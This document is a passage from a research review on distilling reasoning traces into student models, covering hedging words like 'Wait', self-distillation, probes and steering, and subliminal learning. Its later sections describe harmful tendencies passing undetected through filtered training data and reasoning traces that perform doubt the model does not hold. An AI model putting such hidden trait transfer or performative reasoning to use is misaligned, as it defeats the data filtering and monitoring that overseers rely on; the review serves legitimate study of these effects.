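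| Training traces | Average score | Tokens per response | Markers per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 56.7% | 1,275 | 0.01 |
| Intact | 66.3% | 7,234 | 77 |
| All markers removed | 63.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 12,167 | 137 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% | 4,978 | 56 |
| All steps replaced | 44.5% | 5,407 | 38 |

The student trained on shuffled traces used more markers of the R1-style voice than the student trained on intact traces, yet it did slightly worse than the untrained model. More than 92% of its responses opened with a phrase like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on traces with replaced steps would write a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

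The student trained on traces missing 67% of their steps also picked up the style of a reasoning model but did not reason like one. Li and colleagues say it used markers 45 times as often as the untrained model, but their tables imply a far larger multiple. The untrained model averaged at most 0.01 markers per response on each benchmark, while this student averaged between 20 and 90.

### How the two results fit together

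The two papers use "style" and "structure" with overlapping meanings. Lippmann and Yang gave GPT-4o a template with phrases to write, but they also instructed it to restate the problem, weigh alternatives, test results and go back. If GPT-4o followed these steps, its students could learn the procedure as well as the phrases. Li and colleagues tested the two separately. Their student kept most of the gain when they removed the words but left the steps intact. The gain disappeared when the steps no longer followed from each other, even though the words were still there.

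A trace can check its work without announcing it. In the juggler puzzle, it could halve 16 twice to get 4, then multiply 16 by one quarter and get 4 again. Adding "Let me double-check" before the second calculation would make the trace sound more like R1, but the calculation is what might catch a mistake.

Li and colleagues' result is roughly what the register view predicts. But the two experiments used different teachers, and nobody has tried removing the markers from Lippmann and Yang's template traces. If students trained on those edited traces also kept their gains, the case for the register view would be much stronger.

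In both studies, some of the benefit could come from longer responses, whatever their style. Lippmann and Yang's students wrote far longer responses after training on either kind of trace, and those trained on R1's traces, which did best, wrote slightly more than those trained on template traces. Li and colleagues don't report how much their student without markers wrote, but if the cuts were small, its training traces were still long.

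The results of deleting steps are hard to interpret for the same reason, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Deleting every step left only the written-up solutions. The student's responses then shrank to around 600 tokens on average, and its score fell to 49.5%. Shuffling is the most informative case because it made responses longer and still eliminated the gain. Length alone clearly isn't enough, although a student may still need some length to use what it has learned.

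### A teacher that has already seen the solution

Li and colleagues removed words from traces in which the teacher had searched for an answer. The result could be very different if the teacher never needed to search. Kim and colleagues study this case in *self-distillation*, where a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as a worked solution.

They first measured how the extra information changes the way a model writes. They took 100 problems that a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 usually got wrong, and counted how often it used ten hedging words, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". The last column of the table is the average number of hedging words divided by the average length.

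| What the model saw besides the problem | Accuracy | Tokens | Hedges | Hedges per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct solution without its trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A correct solution with its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| Its own response after seeing that solution and trace | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |

Kim and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of information. Let x be the problem, y* an ideal correct response and c the extra material. The information that c provides is

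I(y*; c | x) = H(y* | x) − H(y* | x, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty, as before. They conclude that the more informative c is, the shorter and more confident the response becomes. The formula does guarantee that the full solution is at least as informative as either text derived from it. It doesn't rank those two texts against each other, though, and Kim and colleagues' ordering simply takes one for granted.

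In the second row, the model had a written-up solution, which presumably included the final answer, yet it wrote almost as much as before and hedged nearly as often. This suggests a slightly different explanation, that having a complete trace to follow may reduce hedging more than knowing the answer does.

Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 of its own correct responses. One version of the training used responses written without help, and the other used responses written after seeing a full solution. Training on the unaided responses changed the model's 2024 AIME score little, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on the responses written after seeing a solution lowered that score to 20.2% and lowered the score on the easier MATH500 from 92.2% to 65.5%.

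Both sets contained only correct answers, and the model had written every trace itself. The damage must therefore have come from how the solutions were written. The harmful traces were more confident, but they were also about a sixth as long, with no dead ends and few checks, because a model following a known solution doesn't need them. This probably explains why the loss was so much larger than in Li and colleagues' experiment, where deleting markers left the detours in place.

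A second experiment avoids showing the model a solution. In their paper on information allocation, Kim and colleagues told five models to reason without expressing doubt, then trained each on 800 of its own traces that were still correct. The largest, a 32-billion-parameter student of R1, dropped from 80.0% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, or from 24 problems to 13. The other four also got worse. The selection of problems may have contributed, since problems a model can solve without hesitating are probably easier. The instruction could also have discouraged the models from checking their work, as well as from voicing doubt.

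### Penalising the words

Kim and colleagues tried to isolate the words during reinforcement learning. They changed the score A that GRPO gives each token, but only for the ten hedging words:

A′ = min(A, −0.5)

A "maybe" in a correct solution would normally have a positive score, but now it counted against the model. As training continued, the model's responses became shorter and its accuracy fell, though less than in self-distillation.

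This is the best evidence so far that discouraging the words themselves can do harm, and it favours the tool view. It's also hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that a student can learn without those words. Perhaps the trained model had come to rely on "wait" to start a check, so it lost many of its checks when the word disappeared. Li and colleagues' student started with no such habit and could learn to start checks with other words. A comparison with equally common neutral words would help here, as it would for the phrases inserted into failed attempts.

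An AIME problem shows what a missing check looks like. Six digits fill a grid of two rows and three columns. The two three-digit numbers in the rows must add up to 999, and the three two-digit numbers in the columns must add up to 99. The row condition means that each column's two digits add up to 9. A model trained by self-distillation found this, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. It left out the column condition, which requires the top row's digits to add up to 8 and reduces the count to 45. This error is a silent divergence, because no contradiction arose to prompt a check. A version trained with ordinary GRPO used both conditions, answered 45 and then kept checking.

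### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Confident traces don't always hurt accuracy. Other researchers had reported that self-distillation made models' reasoning shorter and their answers more accurate in chemistry and programming. Kim and colleagues think this happened because the test problems were so similar to the training problems. The chemistry set had only six types of question, and the programming test reused the 131 training problems.

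To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores while cutting responses to as little as an eighth of their length. With 512, the shorter responses began to lower self-distillation's training score relative to GRPO's. On unseen competition problems, self-distillation did worse with fewer training problems, and even training on the full dataset of 14,000 left the model scoring lower than it had before training.

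One student was trained on traces that Kimi K3 generated after being given the reaction products. This student stopped backtracking and still improved greatly at one narrow task, which fits this account.

Kim and colleagues tried to restore the missing hedging words by telling the teacher, which still had the solution, to include as much uncertainty as possible. Hedges rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, and length rose from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens. That is about 10 hedges per 1,000 tokens, more than halfway back to the unaided rate. The student did slightly better than before but still lost a lot of accuracy, so adding doubt to a solution the writer already knows doesn't seem to teach much.

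### The same teacher with and without the solution

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, ran a cleaner comparison by changing only what the teacher knew. They used *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes a trace and the teacher assesses every token. The loss is

L = Σₜ D( p_T(· | x, c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), p_S(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

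where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, D measures how far apart they are, and c is the extra information that only the teacher sees. In ordinary on-policy distillation, c is empty.

The student was Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode on, and the scores are averages over three sets of competition problems.

| Teacher | Student's score | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
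|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% | 3.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.2% | 3.79 |
| Qwen3-8B with the worked solution | 35.0% | 2.54 |
| A copy of the student with the worked solution | 30.8% | Not reported |

The second and third rows use the same teacher, student and training recipe. Showing the teacher the solution turned a small gain into a small loss and made the student write "wait" about a third less often. The gain is uncertain, since the student's score fell on one of the three sets even when the teacher didn't have the solution. The harm from a teacher with the solution is more consistent. When Kaur and colleagues used a copy of the student as its teacher, all five reasoning models they tried got worse, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

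They illustrate how this happens by comparing the two models' probabilities for each token the student wrote:

log p_T(yₜ) − log p_S(yₜ)

A negative value means that training will make the token less likely. In one trace that reached the right answer, the word "but" had a value of −12.70, meaning that the teacher with the solution assigned it about three millionths of the probability that the student did. This is one of a few selected passages, but it fits a broader pattern. With a full solution provided, the median share of positions where no next token had a probability above 25% fell from about 8.3% to 3.5%. A trace could most easily change direction at these positions.

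Kaur and colleagues don't claim that the missing markers caused the loss of accuracy. Across the five self-taught models, backtracking markers fell only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens and hedges from 3.79 to 3.62. Such small changes seem unlikely to explain an accuracy drop of several points. Trace length fell more, to about 80% of its earlier value under the most generous token limit.

The students did at least as well as before when limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and did worse only when allowed much longer traces. They seem to have lost some of their ability to benefit from further search. Cutting off the training traces at 4,096 tokens might have contributed, but training with a teacher that lacked the solution used the same limit and didn't cause this decline. Giving the teacher only the final answer was also less harmful than giving it the full solution, much as in Kim and colleagues'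 table.

### Small students that never finish

A student can fail even when it copies a teacher that really did search. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes small students that keep reconsidering until they run out of space. In one example, a student is asked to describe a computer science degree without using the words "computer" or "science". It thinks of a reasonable description early on, then continues with "Alternatively", "Wait, perhaps I could say that" and "Another way", and never answers. In another example, the student keeps repeating a phrase about seating people around a circle. These students reproduce the form of reflection without the judgment about when to stop, which Yin and colleagues call "formalistic long-time thinking".

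Four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters all did worse after training on Sky-T1, a set of QwQ traces from the same project as Li and colleagues' paper. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH500 fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, but its score on following instructions in English fell from 76.2% to 31.6%. On Blocksworld, a test of planning how to restack blocks, it fell from 10.0% to 2.0%. The traces did the most harm outside mathematics, where long deliberation is less suitable, as Mistral found when its chat model began talking to itself.

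The word "Wait" wasn't enough to cause this. Yin and colleagues built replacement traces by having two ordinary chat models search through possible solutions step by step. When a solution was wrong, they inserted a sentence that included "Wait! something is wrong" and had a model try again. Trained on these traces, Llama-3.1-8B rose to 51.4% on MATH500 and kept its ability to follow instructions. Here the word marked a real mistake, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, including the models that wrote them.

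It also isn't clear how often the small students looped. Yin and colleagues give examples from distilled models, but they report the share of responses without an answer only for models trained on their own data. The highest figures, such as 93.6% on Blocksworld, came not from copying traces but from preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another.

Small size can't be the whole explanation either. Lippmann and Yang's 3-billion-parameter Llama nearly doubled its score after training on R1's traces. Li and colleagues found that seven of eight students improved noticeably after training on 17,000 R1 traces, although Llama-3.1-8B benefited little.

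The student's existing familiarity with the voice may matter more. Kim and colleagues trained several models on LIMO-v2, whose 800 traces contain "Wait" an average of 77 times each. Some models improved by a factor of up to 2.6 on the AIME, while others of similar size and starting score got much worse. The models that improved already assigned a reasonable probability to words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" where the traces used them. The others assigned them very low probability, so they had to learn an unfamiliar way of writing from only 800 examples.

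### Traces in the student's own style

If an unfamiliar style gets in the way, a teacher's solutions might be more useful in the student's own words. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, tested this with a student that already had a strong style. They divide the loss into two parts:

L = L_capability + L_style

The TESSY method has the teacher and student write each reasoning trace together. The teacher supplies the tokens that help solve the problem, such as code and numbers, and the student supplies connecting phrases like "wait" and "but".

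The student starts, since traces tend to open with a stylistic phrase such as "Okay, let's see". It writes up to 20 tokens, and a small classifier finds the point where style ends and problem-solving begins. TESSY discards everything after that point and hands the trace to the teacher. The teacher continues until a second classifier detects a stylistic phrase, and then the student takes over again. Once the reasoning is finished, the student writes the final answer alone.

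The teacher was gpt-oss-120b, the student was Qwen3-8B and the task was programming. The table gives scores on three of the benchmarks.

| Training traces | LiveCodeBench-V5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.1% | 25.4% | 18.8% |
| Written by the teacher | 41.3% | 22.1% | 8.7% |
| Written by the student after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.5% | 19.3% | 14.2% |
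| Written jointly with TESSY | 62.9% | 36.7% | 25.4% |

The teacher's own traces made the student worse, even though the teacher was much better at programming. Replacing the teacher's phrases with the student's raised the score on every benchmark. Earlier, gpt-oss-120b's traces worked better than R1-0528's for base models learning mathematics, so the teacher's style is not harmful in general. Huang and colleagues argue that base models can learn a new style easily, whereas a reasoning model has to unlearn its existing one.

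The traces in the third row were entirely in the student's style, but the student had already seen the answer when it wrote them, and its accuracy still fell. A familiar style isn't enough if the trace contains no real search, as Kim and colleagues found in mathematics.

TESSY also changes more than the wording. When the student writes "Alternatively", the teacher has to continue from there, so the student helps decide when the trace changes direction. TESSY's traces may work better because they change direction where this particular student would. Rewriting a finished teacher trace in the student's phrasing, while keeping every step in place, would separate this effect from the effect of wording.

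*In Their Own Words* (2025) found a similar contrast with a much smaller student. Qwen3-0.6B's performance fell 20.5% after training on raw traces and rose 4.9% after training on traces adapted to it. In both cases, the student learned more when it could keep much of its own way of writing, and neither result suggests that a student needs to sound like its teacher to learn from it.

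## What "wait" and "maybe" signal in a student that learned them by copying

In a student that learned "Wait" from R1's traces, the word might be only a writing habit, though readers tend to take it as a sign that something has gone wrong.

Copying doesn't have to empty the word of meaning, though. Suppose a teacher writes "Wait" after 70% of its wrong steps and 20% of its correct ones, and one step in ten is wrong. A student that can tell wrong steps from correct ones will learn both figures. A student that can't will do best by giving "Wait" the average probability after every step:

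0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%

Counting markers can't distinguish the two students, because both would write "Wait" equally often on the same text, even though only the first student's "Wait" would carry any information about errors.

### Planting an error

*Inherited, Not Invented* describes a test that can. Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error in it. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether a marker appeared within two sentences. A marker after the error is a hit, and a marker after the correct version is a false alarm. They then computed a standard measure from the psychology of perception:

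d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If the marker is equally common with and without an error, d′ is 0.

After zero-RL, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" after 73.7% of the planted errors and after 25.4% of the correct versions. This gives

d′ = z(0.737) − z(0.254) ≈ 0.63 + 0.66 = 1.29

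Much of this model's use of the word comes from reinforcement learning, so the model isn't a good proxy for a distilled student. Its figures from before reinforcement learning are more relevant.

| Model | Markers counted | d′ before reinforcement learning | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL | "Wait" only | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL | Any marker | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | Any marker | 0.82 | 1.02 |
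| OLMo-3.1 32B Think | Any marker | 0.97 | 0.86 |

In all three models, markers were already associated with errors before any reinforcement learning. By then the Think models had trained on reasoning traces, so they are the closest of these models to a student of R1, although they had also gone through preference training. Their results suggest that a model can learn from text roughly when to express doubt, as well as how often.

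In the zero-RL run, "wait" became a better sign of an error, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that reinforcement learning would make the word less meaningful. The word also became more common in the correct versions, rising from 19.9% to 25.4% of them.

The test covers only arithmetic mistakes that someone else planted, and a model may respond differently to its own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) grades the two kinds of error separately for this reason. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a model's response depended on where the error appeared. When researchers put "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply to 1 + 1, the model ended its turn without a correction. When the same wrong answer was in the user's message, the model explained that the sum is 2.

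A trace can also contain an error that is never mentioned and doesn't change the final answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often answer correctly even when their trace contains a planted mistake. The absence of a "wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model missed the error.

### What happens after an inserted "Wait"

A marker such as "wait" might prompt a model to check its work whether or not it signals an error. Kim and colleagues' main test of inserted doubts had no neutral phrase for comparison. Kou and colleagues included one, inserting either "Wait," or "Next," after a correct step. A language model then judged whether the continuation revised that step.

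For the 7-billion-parameter Think model before reinforcement learning, the judge found a revision in 12.2% of continuations after "Wait,", 10.2% after "Hold on," and 3.8% after "Next,". The gap between "Wait," and "Next," was larger, at 36.2 percentage points, for the Qwen2.5-32B base model, which hardly ever writes "wait" itself. If these figures are right, much of the word's effect comes from its ordinary English meaning, which a base model has already learned from human text, so a student wouldn't need to copy the effect from its teacher.

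The figures may well be wrong, however. The judge caught only 27% of the real revisions in 40 continuations that people labelled. Kou and colleagues had also planned a simpler measure, which looks for a changed number in the continuation. It showed no difference between "Wait," and "Next,", but it was even less reliable: a second model confirmed only 5 of 50 flagged changes. The researchers call the experiment inconclusive.

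### Doubts and shifts in belief

Another way to test a doubt is to compare it with the model's internal activations. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses *probes*, small classifiers trained on those activations, to predict which of four options the model will finally choose. Each prediction uses the activations up to some point in the trace. For R1-0528 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the best probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace, compared with 28% for a probe trained on random labels.

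The probe's confidence in an option serves as a measure of the model's belief. On a question about what a line of Python prints, the probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 began discussing the differences in Python 3, and the probe moved to the correct answer at about the same time. On a history question, by contrast, the probe was over 90% confident from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times.

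Boppana and colleagues had another model mark every point where a trace backtracked, reconsidered or reached a sudden insight. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout.

| Model | Turns per step, probe confident throughout | Turns per step, other traces |
|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Turns were about twice as common when the probe's confidence was lower. That supports the idea that they reflect real uncertainty, but the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. R1's overall rate was 0.038 turns per step, which implies that about 15% of its turns came in traces where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. The other traces include some where confidence was low but steady, so the comparison doesn't isolate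 shifts in belief.

Boppana and colleagues found mixed evidence that R1 reconsiders around the time the probe's confidence jumps. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a jump as in other stretches. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions there was no such pattern, and changing the window length changed the results considerably. A reader therefore can't assume that a particular "wait" marks the moment the model's belief changed.

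Both of these models are widely used as teachers. Boppana and colleagues also tested how early probes could read the final answer from the activations of four of R1's Qwen students. In the smallest student, the answer became readable much later than in R1. The smaller students' traces also revealed the answer sooner after the probes could read it. Their reasoning may therefore be less performative, since a small model more often needs the trace to reach an answer. The comparison of turns with confidence covers only the two teachers, so a student could still copy its teacher's turns without the uncertainty that accompanies them.

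### Rechecking that changes nothing

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence on students in *First Try Matters*. Four of their eight models are distilled, including two of R1's original students. They used a language model to find each place a candidate answer appears in a trace, and treated the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right.

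Over 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected it. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Distilled models and models trained with reinforcement learning showed the same pattern, so copying doesn't seem to explain why rechecking is unproductive.

These numbers show that most rechecks are unnecessary, but doubt may still carry information. If a model's first answer is usually right and it rechecks nearly everything, most rechecks will confirm that answer. Doubt would help a reader spot wrong answers if it were more common after them than after right ones, but the share of confirmatory reflections doesn't measure that. The study also leaves out doubt that comes before the first answer, when a check could prevent a silent divergence.

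Kang and colleagues then varied how much rechecking the students copied. They cut traces off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and trained two chat models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, students trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Most of that gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better correction of mistakes.

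Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step matters to the answer. They changed the numbers in a step slightly, made the model answer at once, and recorded how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this with the earlier steps left intact and again with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

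score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

For example, a step that moves the probability by 0.04 in the first case and 0.16 in the second scores 0.10. The score includes the second case because a useful step can look unnecessary when the surrounding steps already contain the same information.

On AIME problems, steps in R1's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call steps with almost no effect *decorative*. Some checks are decorative, but most of the low-scoring steps in the models they examined were intermediate calculations. Large models that aren't considered copies also have decorative steps. In Kimi-K2.6, over 30% of steps on the MATH benchmark scored 0.005 or less. The method works by altering numbers, so it's poorly suited to a step like "Wait, is that right?" that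 contains none.

A decorative check may still be useful. Zhao and colleagues found a direction in the models' activations that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. Adding this direction while a model processed a check it would otherwise have ignored could make the model use the check and correct an earlier error.

### Blocking the words

If a trained model's reasoning depends on these markers, blocking them should hurt its performance. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) introduces NoWait, which blocks a list of words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" during generation. The list comes from the most frequent such words in 32 runs of QwQ-32B. If a model assigns a probability of 60% to "Wait", 30% to "So" and 10% to everything else, blocking "Wait" raises "So" to 75% and the rest to 25%.

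According to *Inherited, Not Invented*, NoWait, which suppresses words like "Wait", only slightly reduces the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning, while Qian and colleagues (2025) found that suppressing such words did harm. Yu and colleagues (2026) blocked 35 markers and concluded that the markers are "surface cues" and that a model can keep reflecting without them. This is plausible, because blocking "Wait" doesn't change the activations that made it likely, and those can still influence the next sentence. Similarly, students trained on traces without markers could still learn to check their work.

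The same may not hold for every student. A word list drawn from QwQ-32B may miss the markers that another model uses most. Kou and colleagues also cite Hwang and colleagues (2026), who found that such words differ between models fine-tuned on a small scale and models given large-scale post-training. If suppressing the words causes little loss of performance, that is evidence against the strongest version of the tool view, in which writing the word itself helps the model reason. The word may still be a good sign of something else that helps.

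### Features that training adds

A *crosscoder* compares a model's activations before and after training. Activations are long lists of numbers that mean little individually, so the crosscoder learns to rebuild them from a small number of active *features*, which often correspond to something recognisable, such as checking a calculation. It uses the same features for both models but learns a separate direction for each feature in each model:

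base activations ≈ Σₖ fₖ bₖ + constant

student activations ≈ Σₖ fₖ sₖ + constant

Here fₖ is how strongly feature k is active, and bₖ and sₖ are its directions in the base and the student. If a feature matters only in the student, bₖ shrinks towards zero. The relative length

‖sₖ‖ / (‖bₖ‖ + ‖sₖ‖)

is therefore near 1 for features that only the student has, near 0 for those that only the base has, and 0.5 for features that matter equally in both.

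Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on Qwen models distilled from R1 (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and their base models. The distilled and base models shared most features. The features that belonged mainly to the distilled models included some for verifying a result and some for self-reflection, and the self-reflection features were often active around the word "wait".

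Removing the features that fired most on words like "Wait" made those words much less likely in the students but barely changed their likelihood in the base models. Part of this difference follows from how Baek and Tegmark chose the features: they removed only those with a relative length above 0.5, which by definition have a weaker direction in the base. Their examples of *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, are more informative. Steering with one feature made a student check its answer to "What is 5-1?" over and over. When continuing the sequence 16, 32, 48 without steering, the student found the next number, 64, and then wrote "But wait, maybe that's too simplistic". Steered with another feature, it gave 64 after a few lines and stopped.

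Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked at the moment just before a model writes "wait". In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, they estimated how much switching off each of 32,768 features would change the probability of "wait", and kept the 50 that promoted it most and the 50 that suppressed it most. The promoting features were mainly active during backtracking. The suppressing features were more varied, and some were active when a trace was starting over or wrapping up.

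They then steered the student as it looked for three primes that add up to 100. Turning one feature up made the student declare its solution the only one and finish. Turning the same feature down made it write "Wait a second, hold on" and look for other possibilities. Some features must make "wait" likely, as with any word, but these features also influenced what the student did over the following sentences, which would be odd if "wait" were only a verbal tic.

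More doubt of this kind didn't make the student more accurate. Troitskii and colleagues steered four features at the start of 100 mathematics problems, and the typical response became 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy stayed close to its original 81% for three features and fell to 61% for the fourth, one of the promoters. These experiments show that internal states control the student's doubts, but not how often those states coincide with real mistakes.

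### New mechanisms or old ones

If a student's doubts depend on something its base model could already detect, they are more likely to mean something. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found evidence of this in the same Llama student. They ran its traces through the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the base's activations 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the student had backtracked. Subtracting the average activation gave a direction:

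v = (mean activation before backtracking) − (mean activation overall)

Adding v, a direction derived entirely from the base model, made the student backtrack far more often, but adding it to the base had no such effect. v also didn't directly raise the score of "Wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base already represents something relevant to backtracking, and that training on traces trains the student to use it.

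The study doesn't establish whether this direction represents uncertainty or something else. The direction is present across much of the trace and doesn't reliably predict when the student will backtrack. The study examined only one model and describes the direction as one component of the mechanism.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, reach a different conclusion about distilled students, although two of them also worked on the earlier paper. They tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base. The base writes the text, and wherever the two models disagree about the next token, a classifier reads the reasoning model's activations and decides what kind of reasoning step is due. A steering direction for that kind of step then pushes the base towards it. The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that this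 hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

| Reasoning model | Base's MATH500 score | Hybrid's score | Reasoning model's score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1's 32B Qwen student | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| R1's 8B Llama student | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1.2% |

Average recovery across all their benchmarks was about 76% for four zero-RL models and 11% for four students of R1. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities its base already has, whereas distillation also adds new ones. Recovery was higher for the larger students, which they explain by saying that larger bases already have more of R1's abilities.

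The researchers acknowledge that the low figure for students might instead reflect a weakness of their method. The students' copied style could be one reason. The steering directions are trained to predict the reasoning model's next token wherever it differs from the base model's, and a student of R1 differs from its base in wording far more than a zero-RL model does. Some of the steering may therefore produce phrases like "Okay, so" instead of improving the mathematics.

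The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The Llama student may have inherited the signal that helps trigger backtracking from its base and learned to respond to it during distillation, which would explain why v works in the student and does nothing in the base. Venhoff and colleagues test whether simple steering can make the base reason like the student, and that would fail if the base lacked the response, even if it had the signal. On this reading, distillation gives the student a way of expressing doubt and connects it to whatever its base could already detect. The quality of the doubts would then depend on the base as well as the teacher.

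### Reading a student's doubts

A "wait" in a distilled model's trace is best read as weak evidence of a nearby error. The OLMo-3 base, which learned the word from text, wrote it after 47.1% of planted errors and 19.9% of correct steps, so seeing the word multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.4. If one step in twenty is wrong, a "wait" raises the estimated chance of an error from 5% to about 11%, and its absence lowers it to about 3%. Most "wait"s would still be false alarms.

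Those odds don't carry over from one model to another. Kou and colleagues found that R1's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student writes "wait" more often on harder problems, with 3.37 uses per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 4.75 and 6.04 on two years of the AIME. The zero-RL version of OLMo-3 shows the opposite pattern, with 17.10 on GSM8K and 7.37 on the 2024 AIME. A monitor that treated frequent "wait"s as a sign of difficulty would be roughly right for the Qwen student but wrong for OLMo-3.

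The rate also depends on sampling settings. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, which makes a model favour its most likely tokens, raised the same OLMo-3 model's rate on the same problems from about 12 to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens.

Anyone who wants to rely on a student's expressions of doubt would need to run the planted-error test on that student, with the prompt, temperature and kind of task they intend to use, and preferably with some of the student's own mistakes among the errors. They would also need to count the markers that the student actually writes, starting with "but" and "perhaps" for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B.

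## Whether identity, values and temperament travel with the voice

A student model that copies its teacher's voice may or may not take on the teacher's character. If the persona view is right, training on anxious traces should also make the student's advice more anxious, and training on reckless ones should make it take more risks. If the voice is only a style of writing, the student's answers should keep their earlier character, even if it often writes "Wait" in its traces.

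### Traits that pass through numbers

The best-known evidence that traits pass from teacher to student comes from *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a trait from data that has no recognisable voice and no visible connection to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write number sequences, code or mathematical reasoning. They then filtered out anything that referred to the trait. A student trained on the rest came to prefer owls too. Teachers with harmful tendencies also passed them on, even through filtered reasoning.

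van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment. Each teacher wrote 30,000 sequences, of which 10,000 went into the student's training data. Control students trained on sequences from the same model without the trait. The Qwen2.5-7B control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, compared with 78% for the student whose teacher favoured him. The sequences themselves gave little away. A classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

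The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Some Qwen students named their teacher's favourite animal less often than the controls did. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in all eight new tasks it tested, so it isn't limited to numbers.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting as the same network. Suppose that giving the teacher its trait changes the shared weights by a small amount Δ. On some input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each weight affects the output. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

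Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, J′, and the overlap becomes η(J′Δ) · (JΔ), which can be positive or negative. (This is a simplified version, for squared error. It guarantees the direction of the step, but not that any particular trait will come through strongly enough to notice.)

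Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the trait to a single direction in the model's activations. They found it by measuring how a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's average activations. When they removed this direction while the teacher was writing its numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Students that acquired the trait had learned a closely aligned direction.

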